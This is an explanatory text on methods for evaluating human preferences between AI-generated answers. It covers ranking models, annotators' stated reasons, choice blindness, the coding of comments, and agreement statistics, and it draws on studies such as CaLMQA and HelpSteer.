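A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three quarters of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the ratios between strengths matter, so doubling every strength leaves the predicted win rates unchanged.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of the three answers and then the better of the remaining two:

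P(A, then B, then C) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

The first fraction is also A's expected first-place share. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that the chance that A ranks above B, counting every place C could take, is still a / (a + b). One set of strengths therefore predicts both the first-place shares and the pairwise win rates.

The physician survey allows a rough check. If the physician's strength is set at 1, GPT-4's two win rates imply strengths of 3.69 for GPT-4 and 2.74 for Meta AI. With these strengths, Meta AI should beat the physician 73% of the time, close to the 74% recovered earlier. GPT-4, Meta AI and the physician should take first place 50%, 37% and 13% of the time. The estimates from the standard deviations were 48%, 36% and 16%, so the fit is reasonable.

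For CaLMQA, the first-place shares can serve as strengths of 55 for GPT-4-Turbo, 36 for Claude-3-Opus and 9 for Mixtral-8x22B. The model then predicts that GPT-4-Turbo ranks above Claude-3-Opus in 60% of rankings and above Mixtral-8x22B in 86%. These predictions fall within the limits worked out earlier, but they depend on the model's assumptions.

Those assumptions can fail. Under Plackett–Luce, adding an answer leaves the odds between the others unchanged (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Both models also use one set of strengths for all annotators, so they can't describe a group with sharply divided tastes. In the first example with 100 annotators, strengths based on first places would predict that A beats B 53% of the time, but A wins only 40%. In the example with a cycle, no strengths could reproduce the results, because a would have to be greater than b, b greater than c, and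 c greater than a.

If every ranking covers the same three models, there is little reason to fit Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce. The three pairwise win rates are already available, and anyone can check them for a cycle. These methods become more useful as the number of models grows. Twenty models have 190 pairwise win rates, which Bradley–Terry summarises with 20 strengths. It can also estimate results for pairs that annotators never compared, and extended versions can adjust for factors such as the order of the answers on the screen. Kirk and colleagues had all four of their chatbots in every ranking but still used Plackett–Luce alongside first-place results, because first-place results ignore the order of the other three chatbots.

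If one model wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit unless researchers add a penalty on extreme values. If researchers split full rankings into implied pairs before fitting Bradley–Terry, the software will usually treat the pairs as independent and report intervals that are too narrow. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the whole rankings avoids this, but it doesn't account for clustering by annotator or question. The usual remedy is to refit the model to each bootstrap sample. *Video2World* did this with Bradley–Terry, drawing 2,000 samples of its source videos.

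## What annotators' stated reasons reveal about their choices

Win rates show which model annotators preferred, but not why. The reasons CaLMQA's annotators gave help explain GPT-4-Turbo's 55% win rate only if the annotators knew what decided their rankings and reported it.

### Stated reasons, causes and predictors

"Reason" can mean several things here. Suppose an annotator reads three answers to "Why do young children drop out of school?", ranks A first and writes that A is the most complete.

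- The stated reason is what the annotator wrote, which is that A is complete.
- The cause is whatever made the annotator put A first. It may have been completeness, but A's headings may also have made it look thorough.
- A predictor is a feature that tends to go with high rankings across many answers. If longer answers usually rank higher, length is a predictor, even if no annotator ever mentions it.

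Researchers can collect stated reasons by reading comments, and find predictors by comparing many answers statistically. To find a cause, they normally need an experiment. For example, they could remove the headings from answer A, keep the words the same, and see whether people still rank that answer first. Yang and colleagues did something similar in their study of lawyers by replacing the weaker answers with longer versions.

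CaLMQA shows how hard it can be to tell whether annotators preferred an answer for the reason they gave or for its length. Completeness was the most common specific reason for a first place, with 41 of the 143 mentions. But GPT-4-Turbo, which won most often, also wrote the longest answers, averaging 473 tokens (words or parts of words) across the whole dataset, compared with 296 for Claude-3-Opus and 305 for Mixtral-8x22B. An annotator impressed only by length could have given the same ranking and comment as one who valued completeness.

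### Ways of asking for a reason

CaLMQA's annotators wrote their reasons as free text, which let them mention things the researchers might not have thought to ask about. The Hindi annotator, for example, liked one answer about history partly because it avoided exact years, on which sources differ. But it is hard to tell why an annotator left something out. Someone who writes only about completeness may also have cared about accuracy and taken it for granted.

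Researchers solve that problem with tick-boxes, which let them ask every annotator about every item on a list. Ticks are also easier to count. However, a box marked "well structured" may suggest a reason the annotator would not otherwise have thought of, and the list can't include reasons the researchers didn't foresee.

Another option is to ask for evidence from the text. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, had people judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and copy two or three sentences that supported each judgement. They preferred this to free text because a program can check that the sentences come from the page. In earlier work they cite, requiring open-ended comments produced many unhelpful ones.

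It also matters whether annotators give their reasons before reading the answers or after ranking them. If they write down their criteria beforehand, they can't invent them to fit the ranking, but they may not foresee what will matter or may not stick to what they wrote. If they are asked afterwards, they can base their reasons on the actual answers, but they may make up a justification for a choice they have already made.

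Questions earlier in the task can suggest reasons to annotators. Before ranking the answers, CaLMQA's annotators judged each one's factual accuracy and omissions. They also saw a suggestion in the labelling program to comment on whether it was helpful, complete, fluent, clear and natural. They had therefore been asked to consider completeness twice before they explained a ranking.

The same problem affects *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai et al., COLING 2025). Annotators rated answers for factuality, amount of information and formality, and also explained which answer they preferred. In the 50 longest explanations, these three aspects came up most often. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that the task itself may have caused this, but they also take the result as further confirmation that the three aspects cover the key factors.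 That confirmation is weak if the task put those aspects in annotators' minds.

Prompting probably doesn't explain everything in CaLMQA. Annotators had judged accuracy as well as omissions, yet only 7 of the 143 mentions say that the winning answer was more factual. A more likely explanation is that accuracy seldom separated the two leading models, so annotators may have cared about it a great deal and still rarely given it as a reason. They found no factual problems in 68 of GPT-4-Turbo's 100 answers and 70 of Claude-3-Opus's. The gap was larger for omissions, with none found in 75 of GPT-4-Turbo's answers and 61 of Claude-3-Opus's.

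Researchers could directly measure the effect of prompting by giving half the annotators a form without the earlier questions and comparing the two groups' stated reasons.

### The argument that stated reasons are unreliable

The main argument against trusting stated reasons comes from psychology. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applies it to people who compare AI answers. It can be set out in four premises:

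1. People's choices can depend on something they don't mention. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in 1977 in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason.
2. People can produce a reason anyway. The participants explained their choices by differences that they believed they saw between the stockings.
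3. People can even give reasons for a choice they did not make. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces, then secretly swapped the choice. Participants caught only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring faces they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.
4. A reader can't easily tell these explanations from genuine ones. In Wu's own experiment, the two kinds were about equally long and took about as long to write.

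If all four are true, a convincing comment is weak evidence of what decided a ranking.

The argument is weakest where it moves from showing that people can give wrong reasons for their choices to claiming that they usually do. The stockings were identical, so any reason based on quality had to be wrong, but answers to a question often differ in obvious ways. When a Fijian speaker ranks an answer last and says this is because it is in English, we have little reason to doubt the explanation. Choice blindness also varies with the subject. In later experiments on moral attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed 33% to 50% of the swaps.

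### An experiment with swapped answers

To test choice blindness on AI answers, Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific for what looked like an ordinary comparison task. Each person read 20 conversations, each with two possible AI replies side by side, and picked the better reply. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, told them they had selected it and asked why. On four of these pages, the reply was the one they had rejected.

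Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Accounting for each person having four swaps would widen the interval somewhat but would not change the conclusion.

But a person can miss a swap without giving a false reason. Wu used language models to sort the explanations by the reply they described, then checked the results by hand.

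| What the explanation did | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected reply on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 explanations based on the rejected reply are the clearest cases of choice blindness. In one, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected reply, which said Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this reply as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about brightness.

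The 69 explanations based on the original choice suggest the opposite. These people wrote about something no longer on the screen, so they evidently remembered what they had liked. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine participants who had not objected to any swap described what had happened. Others may have assumed the website had made a mistake and carried on so they could finish a paid task. The 91% is therefore better understood as the share of swaps people didn't report.

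The conditions also made swaps easy to miss. The replies were short, at 50 to 500 characters, and the page showed only one of them, without the label A or B. Many of the choices may have been close, since participants agreed with the preferences recorded in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who only slightly preferred one reply may be willing to defend the other.

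CaLMQA's annotators, who spent 20 to 40 minutes on each question and took notes, would probably have noticed if someone had swapped their first and last choices. But Wu's experiment tests only whether people notice a false record of their choice, so it can't show whether the reasons CaLMQA's annotators gave for their actual choices were correct.

### Evidence that people know why they chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested ordinary explanations more directly. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies and had them make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated each attribute's weight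 from the choices and compared these estimates with the reports.

The average correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some participants had an easy task because they had used only one attribute. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People might estimate their own weights well by inferring them from their past choices. To check, Morris and colleagues showed one person's choices to another and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers', at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the choosers seem to have known something that an outsider could not infer from the choices alone. Decision scientists had predicted that the choosers would do much worse, with an average correlation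 of 0.44 for homes.

Annotators who rank long answers have a harder time reporting how they chose. The table named every attribute, whereas an annotator has to notice that one answer explains more causes or has a clearer structure. The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and accuracy still ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

Participants first described their choices in their own words, but the reported correlations come from the scales and tick-boxes that followed. The results are therefore better evidence for structured questions than for free text like CaLMQA's. Researchers who rank model answers could use the same order, asking for free text first, so that the tick-box list can't influence it, and then for ratings of specific features.

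These findings are compatible with the stockings experiment. A person might correctly report that they care more about a home's size than its kitchen without realising that they favour whichever home is on the right. Similarly, an annotator may know that they value completeness but not that headings make an answer seem more complete.

### How asking for a reason affects the judgement

Asking for a reason can be worthwhile even if the reason is wrong, because it may make people judge more carefully. McDonnell and colleagues tested this with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers judged whether a web page was relevant to a search, and in one of the two versions of the task they also copied the sentences that supported their judgement. The researchers compared the judgements from both versions with official ones from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations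 of search systems.

| | Judgement only | With supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single judgement | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five judgements combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These gains came without anyone using the copied sentences. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so part of the gain may also have come from careless workers avoiding the version with more work. The small increase in time applies only to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, who were 8% of the workers but made about half of the judgements.

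When second workers saw the first workers' judgements and supporting passages, they corrected 82% of the errors and introduced no new ones. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues) also reports more reliable judgements, but it seems to draw on the same 10,000 or so judgements, so it adds little independent evidence. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues later used the method to collect about 25,000 more judgements for *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018).

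It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to ranking long answers. An annotator can often point to a passage to show that an answer is relevant, but no passage shows that it is the most complete, because that depends on what the other two leave out. CaLMQA's annotators had also examined every answer closely before they explained their ranking, so the explanation probably had less room to improve the ranking. A second annotator could still check whether an answer praised for completeness really covered more than the other two.

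### What predicts the ratings

Researchers can also look for factors that predict ratings, which does not require annotators to explain themselves. Arora and colleagues did this for CaLMQA's five-point ratings. They fitted a separate statistical model for each possible predictor and calculated its marginal R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictor accounts for. The measure excludes variation that comes from some annotators being stricter than others.

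| Predictor | Marginal R-squared |
|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.740 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.560 |
| Answer in the right language | 0.327 |
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.189 |
| Culturally specific or agnostic question | 0.061 |

Omissions are the best predictor, which fits with completeness being the most common stated reason. But the predictors overlap, since an answer that misses the point may be incomplete, inaccurate and in the wrong language at once, so the 74% for omissions and the 56% for accuracy are not separate shares of the ratings. Estimating what each predictor adds would require a single model containing all of them.

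Refusals may explain part of the difference between omissions and accuracy. A model that apologises for not understanding the question leaves out everything but makes no false claims about the subject. In Fijian, 15 of Mixtral-8x22B's 20 answers were in the wrong language, some of them refusals in English. The Fijian annotator found major omissions in 17 of the 20 but no major factual problems in any. Accuracy would poorly predict the ratings of such answers, even if the annotator cared deeply about it.

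The larger problem is that the same person judged the omissions and gave the rating. An annotator who dislikes an answer may look harder for omissions, or may mark a gap as major because the answer seems poor. The correlation would then be high even if omissions had little effect on the rating. The R-squared values do show that annotators' ratings were consistent with the faults they recorded, which would be surprising if they had rated carelessly. Having one person mark omissions and another rate the answers would give a stronger test.

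Kamoda and colleagues found a different order, with factuality the most predictive. They took 300 English questions from the same Reddit forum that supplied CaLMQA's culturally agnostic questions. Each question had two answers from forum users and two from ChatGPT, and three annotators rated each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers then fitted this formula for overall acceptability, on a scale from 0 to 3:

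acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × F − 0.739 × I − 0.335 × S

F, I and S measure how far the answer falls short on factuality, amount of information and formality, from 0 for ideal to 1 for the worst rating. An answer with the worst factuality rating but no other faults would score about 0.95, while one with far too little or too much information would score about 2.26. On answers set aside for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.853 with the actual ratings.

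Kamoda and colleagues describe factuality as having about three times the weight of information, but this depends on the scales, and a single step matters about equally on both. Factuality had four levels, so a drop of one level subtracts a third of 2.048, or 0.68 points. Information had only "not enough", "sufficient" and "too much", so one step away from the ideal subtracts the full 0.739.

Other differences between the studies may have affected the order. Kamoda and colleagues dropped questions that ChatGPT had declined to answer, which removed some of the cases where omissions are most obvious. They also gave annotators ten web pages for checking facts, so errors may have been easier to find. As in CaLMQA, the same annotators rated the separate aspects and gave the overall rating.

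The reasons annotators give can differ from the factors that predict ratings. Formality was one of the three aspects that annotators mentioned most in the longest explanations, but it had the smallest weight in the formula. This comparison is rough because the explanations were about preferences between answers, while the formula predicts ratings of single answers.

That distinction applies to CaLMQA too, where the R-squared values describe ratings and the stated reasons describe rankings. Ratings and rankings can disagree. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge four AI systems on 27 questions. One system had the best average ratings for completeness, factual grounding and legal correctness but the worst mean rank, at 2.67. The system with the best mean rank, 2.33, had the worst ratings for grounding and legal correctness.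 The differences are small and could be due to chance, since there were only 54 rankings. Nguyen and colleagues say that their procedure did not measure which features of the answers caused the disagreement. Written reasons for the rankings would have given them possible explanations to test.

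## How reasons are sorted into categories

Researchers can't count annotators' reasons until they decide which comments mean the same thing. CaLMQA's Hindi annotator praised one answer because it "covers the topic in its entirety" and another because it "explains all the points needed" to play a card game. Both comments are about completeness. Researchers call sorting comments by meaning "coding". A coder, who can be a person or a program, assigns each comment to one or more categories from a list called a codebook.

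### Coding step by step

Coders who build their categories from the comments usually work like this:

1. They read a sample of comments and note each reason in a few words.
2. They group similar notes into draft categories.
3. They define each category in a sentence and add a real comment as an example.
4. They try the draft on more comments, look for any that fit no category or several, and revise the definitions.
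5. Once the categories stop changing, they code every comment with the final version, including those they coded with earlier drafts.

For example, a first draft of the category list might cover only answers that give more information. If a comment then praised an answer for leaving out exact dates, the coders would have to add a category.

Arora and colleagues built CaLMQA's categories in this way, revising them as they went, and coded the comments by hand. They did this separately for comments on rankings, factual accuracy and general quality, so they ended up with three codebooks. The one for rankings has 12 categories in three groups:

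| Group | Category | What the comment praises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Complete | Covering everything | "covers the topic in its entirety" |
| Content | Explanation or examples | Useful explanation or examples | "better explained" |
| Content | Details or background | Detail or necessary background | "has detailed information about the methods" |
| Content | Appropriately general | Staying general where that suits the question | Gives a timeline without exact years |
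| Language and format | Language | Fluent or less AI-like writing | "sounds more human-like" |
| Language and format | Structure | Better organisation | "has a very natural structure" |
| Language and format | Simple or clear | Being simple, clear or to the point | "slightly clearer" |
| Language and format | Succinct | Saying a lot in few words | "density of content in a few lines" |
| Factuality and relevance | Factual | Greater accuracy | "more factual" |
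| Factuality and relevance | Relevant | Fitting the question best | "relevant though not specific to Burundi" |
| Factuality and relevance | No issues | Having no apparent faults | "had no notable issues" |
| Factuality and relevance | Partial answer | Answering at least part of the question when the others may not | "the only one that tries to answer the question" |

Coders also need a rule for comments that give several reasons. If each comment can have only one code, the coder has to pick the main reason. CaLMQA allows several codes. One annotator wrote that an answer was well structured, easy to follow and covered all the information, which could count as structure, clarity and completeness. Multiple codes keep more of what annotators wrote, but they give more weight to people who list many reasons and don't show which reason mattered most.

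An answer can also come first because of flaws in the other two. The example of a partial answer comes from a question about medication. The winner was preferred because it tried to answer the question, while the other two only pointed out differences between the drugs.

### Comments that fit more than one category

Several comments quoted in CaLMQA are hard to categorize. One annotator called an answer "more detailed and factual" than the others. Detail belongs to the category "content" and accuracy to "factuality and relevance", so the comment fits both. Counting it in both makes sense if the annotator had two reasons, but the annotator could also have meant that the answer contained more correct facts, which is arguably one reason.

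"No issues" fits oddly in the factuality and relevance group, because an annotator who finds "no notable issues" hasn't named a fact and may also be thinking of grammar or omissions. This affects how to read the group's total, since "no issues" accounts for 10 of its 26 mentions, compared with 7 for answers that were more factual.

A difference in length can count as content or as format, depending on which answer wins. Suppose one answer to "Why do young children drop out of school?" describes six causes at length, and another names the same six in a short list. Someone who prefers the long answer will probably praise its detail, which is coded as content, while someone who prefers the short one may call it succinct, which is coded as language and format. Wins by longer answers will therefore tend to be coded as content. This makes GPT-4-Turbo's lead on content in CaLMQA harder to interpret,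 because that model also wrote the longest answers of the three.

The word "specific" can also fit more than one category. CaLMQA's category for simple and clear answers includes "specific" ones, meaning answers that are to the point. But when an annotator preferred an answer that was "slightly more specific to Western Europe", Arora and colleagues used the comment as an example of factuality and relevance. In another comment, apparently about the same question, an annotator complained that GPT-4-Turbo's answer gave generic reasons with little detail about Western Europe, which counts as a fault of content in the codebook for general comments.

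Answers about the wrong country are harder still. If someone asks how Burundians buried their kings and the answer describes a Rwandan funeral, a coder could call it:

- irrelevant, because it answers a different question;
- incomplete, because it leaves out everything about Burundi;
- false, if it presents Rwandan customs as Burundian.

CaLMQA's three codebooks put the same complaint in different categories. In the table above, the comment that an answer was not specific to Burundi is the example for "relevant". When the Kirundi annotator made the same complaint in a comment on accuracy, it counted as a factual issue called "different culture". In a general comment, it counted as unhelpfulness. This isn't a mistake, because the codebooks cover different parts of the form, but researchers can't add up the counts from all three.

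An annotator's own description of a reason doesn't always make its category clear. One Hindi annotator praised an answer's "writing style" for avoiding exact years, which suggests language, but explained that sources differ on the years, which suggests accuracy. Arora and colleagues used the comment as their example of an appropriately general answer, which is a content reason.

A single category can also include opposite preferences. One annotator found an answer more readable because it listed information as points, while the German annotator thought that lists looked artificial. When annotators commented on lists of facts, they were negative about 5 answers, neutral about 18 and positive about 2. A count for "structure" shows that layout mattered, but a developer who added more bullet points because of it could make the answers worse for some readers.

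Written rules can settle many of these cases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the annotators of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia's dataset of human preferences, detailed rules about length. An answer that is long because it contains irrelevant details is at fault for coherence, and one so short that it leaves out important information is at fault for correctness and completeness. Length counts as a reason in itself only when two answers are otherwise tied. Coders could use the same rules.

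It also helps to put the codes that are hardest to tell apart in the same group. In CaLMQA, "complete" and "details" both belong to content, so confusing them does not change the content total. But a coder who takes "better explained" to mean "clearer" counts the mention under language and format instead of content.

### Separating decisive reasons from mentions

Counting how often a reason is mentioned doesn't show whether it decided the choice, so Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, also recorded which reasons were decisive. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two answers to a question and explain the choice in a paragraph. They compared these explanations with ones that crowd workers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The study is now mainly of historical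 interest, since its experts judged answers by GPT-3 and forum users.

Xu and colleagues hand-coded 50 justifications from each group. They looked for nine aspects, such as factuality and completeness, and marked whether each had decided the choice.

The experts mentioned factuality 36 times, more than any other reason, and the crowd workers mentioned it 20 times. Completeness was the decisive reason 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowd workers. The crowd workers based their choice on conciseness or specific details more often than the experts did. For both groups, the most common decisive reason was that an answer was easy to understand, so counting mentions alone would have given a different impression of what decided the experts' choices.

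The difference in factuality is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in completeness could be. If the 100 justifications were independent, an exact test would give p ≈ 0.002 for factuality and p ≈ 0.2 for completeness.

Expertise is also only one possible explanation. The two groups judged different questions, and the crowd workers had source documents to check answers against. The crowd workers' justifications were optional, and the experts' were about three times as long, which left more room to mention factuality.

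Identifying the decisive reason takes judgement. One expert, comparing two answers about baldness, chose the one that covered both hormonal and environmental causes. The expert added that the other answer gave only one theory, which might not be fully accurate. Xu and colleagues treat completeness as decisive here, but the expert also raised doubts about accuracy. Human coders can weigh this kind of context, and other coders can check their decisions, but the process takes a long time.

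### Counting keywords

*HelpSteer3-Preference* has more than 40,000 pairs of responses. At least three annotators judged each pair and justified their choice in one or two sentences, which is too much text to code by hand. Wang and colleagues instead chose keywords for five attributes from the 500 most common words in earlier justifications. For each attribute, they calculated the percentage of justifications that contained at least one of its keywords.

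| Attribute | Some of the keywords | Justifications with a keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | clear, relevant, repetitive, format | 49.5% |
| Correctness | accurate, complete, missing, information | 49.4% |
| Verbosity | detailed, long, succinct | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | helpful, useful, instruction | 16.5% |
| Complexity | simple, easy, depth | 9.2% |

The categories behind these figures differ from CaLMQA's, so comparing the two does not show that Nvidia's annotators cared more about correctness. "Complete" is a correctness keyword here but a content reason in CaLMQA. "Relevant" belongs with coherence here and with factuality in CaLMQA. "Detailed" and "succinct" both count as verbosity here, but CaLMQA puts them in different groups.

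Applying the published keywords to comments from CaLMQA shows how much the results can differ:

| Comment | Group in CaLMQA | Attribute by keyword |
|---|---|---|
| "covers the topic in its entirety" | Content | None |
| "has detailed information about the methods" | Content | Verbosity and correctness |
| "slightly clearer" | Language and format | Coherence |
| "more readable because the information is listed as points" | Language and format | Correctness and coherence |
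| "had no notable issues" | Factuality and relevance | None |

The comment about readability counts as correctness only because it contains the word "information".

Keyword matching can also miss a reason because of a word's ending. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 2024 predecessor, include a sample justification that compares two answers about photosynthesis. According to the justification, both answer the question "correctly", but one is better because of its style, "formatting" and additional "facts". The keyword lists include "correct", "format" and "fact", but not these longer forms, so a program that matches whole words finds no keywords. A program that matches parts of words would count correctness as a reason for the preference, even though both answers were correct.

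Longer comments are more likely to contain a keyword, so annotators who write more will seem to care about more things. In the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, justifications average 144 characters, and 41.9% contain a correctness keyword. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they average 483 characters, and 67.7% contain one. The two sets cover different kinds of questions, but Wang and colleagues also attribute the difference to length.

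Keyword counting is fast and takes little effort, and anyone with the keyword list can repeat it exactly. It works best for comparing similar comments of similar length, such as those on two versions of a model.

### Coding with a language model

A language model can classify "covers the topic in its entirety" as a comment about completeness even though the word "complete" doesn't appear. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried this alongside keyword matching in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They prompted Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a 2024 Nvidia model, with a series of yes-or-no questions about each justification, such as whether it discussed "the correctness or completeness" of the responses.

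| Attribute | Found by keywords | Found by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The language model found every attribute far more often than the keyword search did, but the keyword figures look doubtful. The 2025 paper, which gives the same keywords, reports 67.7% for correctness and 66.5% for coherence in this dataset, while the 2024 paper reports 12.9% and 3.5%. Neither paper explains the difference. The 2024 analysis used only one justification per pair, but this is unlikely to be the reason, since those justifications were about as long as the rest. The higher figures seem more plausible because the justifications were about 100 words long and the keyword lists include common words such as "information". If the higher figures are right,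 the keyword search found correctness and coherence more often than the language model did.

The results also depend on how the question is worded. The language model classified 61.4% of justifications as discussing correctness or completeness, but only 16.0% as discussing how truthful the responses were, and 63.7% as discussing how informative they were. Much of the "correctness" in this dataset may therefore be closer to "content" in CaLMQA.

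The questions also cover only what an annotator discusses in a justification. An annotator who writes that two answers are equally accurate has discussed accuracy, but accuracy did not decide the choice. Researchers could ask the language model which reason was decisive, but they would need to check a sample of its codes against codes assigned by people.

Wang and colleagues also asked about ten matters of style, such as whether the responses were friendly, funny or persuasive. Only 5.9% of justifications mentioned any of them, which the team took as a sign that annotators had followed the guidance to focus on substance. But annotators swayed by a friendly tone might not have said so, because the guidelines told them to prioritise following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity.

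### Fixing the criteria in advance

Researchers can also choose the categories before anyone judges the answers. Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, describe a contest in which AI systems predicted which of two answers people would prefer. To collect the human preferences, the organisers had 15 annotators compare pairs of answers on five criteria:

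- relevance, or how well the answer follows the prompt and completes the request;
- naturalness, or how human-like it is;
- truthfulness;
- safety;
- overall quality.

Annotators considered each criterion separately. They could choose either answer, or mark both as good or both as bad, and they also wrote explanations.

Like tick-boxes, this form makes every annotator consider every item. An annotator who chooses "Both are good" for truthfulness has considered it and found no problem with either answer. Every judgement also uses the same criteria, so nobody has to interpret comments before counting them.

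ELOQUENT has no criterion for completeness, clarity or length. If two annotators prefer an answer because it is more complete, one might record that under relevance, whose definition includes completing the request, and the other only under overall quality.

The separate judgements also don't show how much each criterion mattered. If answer A is more truthful, B is more natural and A is better overall, truthfulness may have outweighed naturalness, or something that isn't on the list may have done so. Coding the written explanations could help show which. Mikhailov and colleagues instead used them as a standard for judging the explanations that the competing AI systems produced.

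The same form could work for a three-way comparison, with annotators ranking all three answers on each criterion. They would make five rankings per question instead of one.

### Inferring reasons without comments

Many datasets record which answer people preferred but not why. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the most likely reasons behind people's choices in 18,319 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. For each conversation, they showed GPT-4o the question, both answers and the person's choice.

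GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels, which it grouped into 230 categories by merging similar ones, such as "brevity" and "concise". Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the conversations. A conversation could have more than one category, and the most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

These percentages describe GPT-4o's guesses, so they aren't comparable with counts of reasons that annotators gave. The instructions also specified "stylistic" reasons, which may have favoured reasons about clarity over reasons about accuracy.

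To check GPT-4o's guesses, the researchers showed examples to 50 people and asked them why someone else had preferred the chosen answer. Participants could select several of six options, including GPT-4o's reason and "other reasons". They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8%. This shows that GPT-4o's reasons seemed plausible, but the participants were guessing too. In the study of homes and films described earlier, observers were worse at explaining choices than the people who had made them.

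Some of the merged categories are also very broad. "Clarity" combines 474 labels, including "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery". "Concise" includes "simplicity of language", which CaLMQA would count as simple or clear rather than succinct. The 1% cut-off can remove reasons that matter a lot for a few questions. Answers about the wrong country were a serious problem in Kirundi, but that reason might never reach 1% in a large collection of English conversations.

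The method's main advantage is that it can cover thousands of choices that nobody explained. It can also find reasons that a short list would miss. For example, the 21 categories include humour and engagement, neither of which has its own category in CaLMQA's ranking codebook. Researchers who have written comments could instead use a language model to suggest categories from those comments, then have people check the merged categories before coding begins.

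## How far annotators and coders agree

Another annotator might have ranked CaLMQA's answers differently, another coder might have sorted the written reasons differently, and even the same annotator might change a ranking a week later. Researchers check these possibilities separately by having several annotators rank the same answers (inter-annotator agreement), asking an annotator to repeat earlier judgements, and having several coders sort the same comments (inter-coder agreement). Good results on one check don't guarantee good results on another. For example, coders can all agree that an annotator praised an answer for being complete, even if no other annotator would have ranked that answer first.

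### Measuring agreement

Suppose annotators X and Y each rank answers from models A, B and C to six questions:

| Question | X's ranking | Y's ranking | Implied pairs in the same order | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, B, C | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, A, C | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C | B, A, C | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | B, C, A | C, B, A | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
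| 6 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Percentage agreement is the share of judgements that match, so it depends on what counts as a judgement. X and Y gave the same full ranking on 2 of the 6 questions (33%), chose the same first place on 3 (50%), and put 12 of the 18 implied pairs in the same order (67%). Part of the difference arises because some kinds of judgement are more likely to match by chance. Two random full rankings without ties match one time in six, because there are six possible orders, while random first places match one time in three and random pair orders one time in two.

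Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The expected agreement depends on how often each annotator chose each option. X put A first four times and B twice, while Y put each model first twice. The expected agreement on first places is therefore (4/6 × 2/6) + (2/6 × 2/6) + (0 × 2/6) = 0.33, and kappa is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

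Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

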